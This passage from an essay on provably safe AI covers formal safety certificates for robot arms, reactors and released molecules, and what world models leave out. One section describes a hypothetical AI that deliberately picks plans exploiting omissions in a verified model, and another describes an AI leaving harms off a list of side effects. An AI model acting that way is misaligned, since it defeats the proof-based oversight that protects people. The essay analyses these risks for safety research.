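| **Computation** | Practical for short motions and simple limits | Practical with few variables | Far out of reach |
| **Formalization** | Verified models of similar machines | A few small reaction models | Almost nothing |
| **Agreement with reality** | Excellent | Good within the tested range | Known only for the effects that people tested |
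| **Assumption most likely to fail** | The sensors detect everyone nearby | The model includes every reaction that matters | The list of possible harms is complete |

Suppose the tip of a robot arm moves at 2 metres per second, the controller takes 0.1 seconds to react, and the arm then brakes evenly to a stop in 0.3 seconds. The tip travels half a metre before it stops, and a person walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second covers another 0.64 metres in the same time. The arm therefore has to begin reacting while the person is at least 1.14 metres away. All these numbers come from measurements, and a derivation from quantum theory would not improve them. The proof does not guarantee safety if the sensors miss the person.

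**The chemical plant.** Take a stirred tank in which a reaction gives off heat and a coolant at temperature $T_c$ carries it away. The temperature $T$ follows

$$C\,\frac{dT}{dt}=Q\,e^{-E/(RT)}-h\,(T-T_c),$$

where $C$ is the heat capacity of the contents, $Q$ sets the overall rate of heating, $E$ is the energy barrier of the reaction, $R$ is the gas constant, and $h$ is the strength of the cooling. The heating grows much faster with temperature than the cooling does. Let $E$ be 100 kilojoules per mole and the coolant 300 kelvin, and suppose that at 350 kelvin the cooling removes heat twice as fast as the reaction produces it. The tank then cools down. But at 360 kelvin the reaction produces 2.6 times as much heat as before, while the cooling removes only 1.2 times as much. The heating now wins, and the tank runs away.

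Safety is easy to prove here. If the cooling exceeds the heating at 350 kelvin, a tank that starts below that temperature can never rise past it. The calculation ignores that the reaction uses up its ingredients, which is a cautious choice for a simple reaction.

Here the missing derivation does matter, because chemists can calculate $E$ from Schrödinger's equation only approximately. An error of 10 kilojoules per mole, which is not unusual for common methods, changes the predicted rate at 350 kelvin by a factor of about 30. Engineers therefore measure the rate instead.

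People measure only the reactions they think of. In 2007, a reactor at T2 Laboratories in Florida exploded and killed four people. After its cooling failed, the contents became hot enough to start a second reaction, between sodium and the solvent. Even a rigorous proof would not have accounted for this second reaction if its model included only the first.

In the late 1920s, chemists developed chlorofluorocarbons as a safe refrigerant, because they don't burn and are hardly toxic. A certificate specifying only those two properties would have been correct. In 1974, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out that the same compounds drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and the chlorine destroys ozone. Better quantum chemistry in 1930 could have predicted each step of that reaction, but only if someone had thought to ask what the compounds would do in the stratosphere.

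Because mass is conserved, a machine that contains a gram of some compound cannot release two grams of it, so a certificate can limit the total dose even if nobody understands the compound's effects. This doesn't work for a virus, which multiplies inside the people it infects.

So gaps in fundamental physics do not prevent proofs about robot arms, and for chemical plants engineers can use measurements to make up for them. The gaps do rule out the strictest kind of world model, which would derive every law from the laws for particles. For the molecule, even a complete physics would leave the biology and the list of harms unfinished.

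### An AI that looks for what the model omits

The first section's allowance for model error, $(1-\epsilon)^n$, treats errors as random, which is reasonable for a robot with no interest in the outcome but not for an AI system that wants to do harm. Suppose a million plans have valid safety proofs, and one of them does harm in a way the model leaves out. A random choice would pick that plan one time in a million, but an AI system that wants the harm and can recognize the plan would pick it every time, so $\epsilon$ would no longer mean anything as a probability.

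The omission can be quite ordinary. For example, the model of the robot arm might assume a fixed load. If an AI picks up something heavy enough to double the moving mass, the arm needs 0.6 seconds to stop instead of 0.3 with the same braking force, and the safe distance grows from 1.14 metres to 1.92. Omohundro's own example is an adversary who tampers with the manufacture of steel beams, so that the engineer's formula for their strength no longer holds. The Rowhammer attack on memory chips similarly exploits physics that the programmer's model leaves out.

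Exotic physics is a much smaller worry. Omohundro suggests treating unproved steps in physics as axioms. One such step is molecular chaos, the assumption that molecules about to collide are independent. Omohundro adds that this is "risky in an adversarial context" because a powerful AI might control matter well enough to break the assumption. For air, that is close to impossible. A tiny error in a molecule's path typically grows more than a hundredfold at each collision, so it grows by a factor of more than $10^{20}$ over ten collisions, which take about 1.5 nanoseconds. To steer molecules for even that long, an AI would have to position them to within far less than the width of a proton.

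Particles above Carroll's energy limit are also hard to produce. A commenter pointed out that cosmic rays exceed it, and Omohundro replied that an adversary would need something like the 27-kilometre accelerator at CERN to make such particles. A certificate can reasonably assume that there is no such accelerator on site.

Software has the same problem. A commenter imagined an AI program that sends a series of normal requests to an old database server and happens to trigger an unknown bug. To prove the program harmless, the verifier would need a model of every system it might contact. Omohundro's strategy is to prove instead that no request can harm a given server, which is feasible because the server's owner has its code. This strategy also explains why a programme about safe AI now spends its money on protecting ordinary software. It doesn't extend to bodies and ecosystems, because they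 have no code that anyone can rewrite.

The other defence is to give the AI very few choices. If the AI that runs the water tank can only choose among four pump speeds, engineers can try all four on the real tank and look for surprises, including effects missing from the model. They would still need to consider harmful sequences of choices, but a simple rule such as one change per hour keeps these manageable. A DNA order of 1,000 letters, by contrast, has about $10^{602}$ possible forms. Ammann's plan also includes run-time monitors, which help if the harm is slow enough to stop.

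### What cheap proofs change

Dickson predicted in 2024 that AI would not be a major help in proving AI actions safe until it was superintelligent, if then. Dickson accepted that AI would get better at proving theorems, but thought the hard parts were modelling and specification. Omohundro was more hopeful, and in September 2024 wondered whether OpenAI's o1 model was "the enabling event I've been waiting for".

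The optimists were right about proofs. In a later talk, also titled *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) reported that AI systems' success rate at verifying programs had risen from 68 to 96 percent in a year. When the AI had to write both the program and the proof, it succeeded 82 percent of the time in Dafny, a programming language designed for verification, and 27 percent in Lean. A year later, AI systems write Lean proofs millions of lines long.

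The engineers of the braking car could then produce a separate certificate for every combination of tyre, load and weather, instead of one certificate with a very wide margin. Companies could replace old software with verified versions. Dalrymple also expects AI developers to use proof checkers in training, because a checker requires correctness in every case, so it is harder to game than a set of tests.

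Failing to find a proof is also more informative when proofs can be produced quickly. When a proof took a specialist months, a missing proof usually meant that nobody had paid for one. If a strong AI prover searches for a day and finds nothing, it is more likely that the action is unsafe in the model or that the margins are too wide. Sometimes the search will find the exact case that goes wrong.

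Somebody still has to drive the car on ice to find out how well it brakes. AI can help plan such tests and suggest reactions or side effects that a model has left out, and it may become very good at this. But the verifier cannot confirm that the list of reactions and side effects is complete, and if the suggestions come from the system that the proof is supposed to restrain, that system has an obvious reason to leave something off. People also have to decide how much risk is acceptable. The tank's owners can agree among themselves on 1 in 10,000, but the people put at risk by a released molecule may live in other countries. Ammann's plan lists finding a fair way to set such limits as an unsolved problem.
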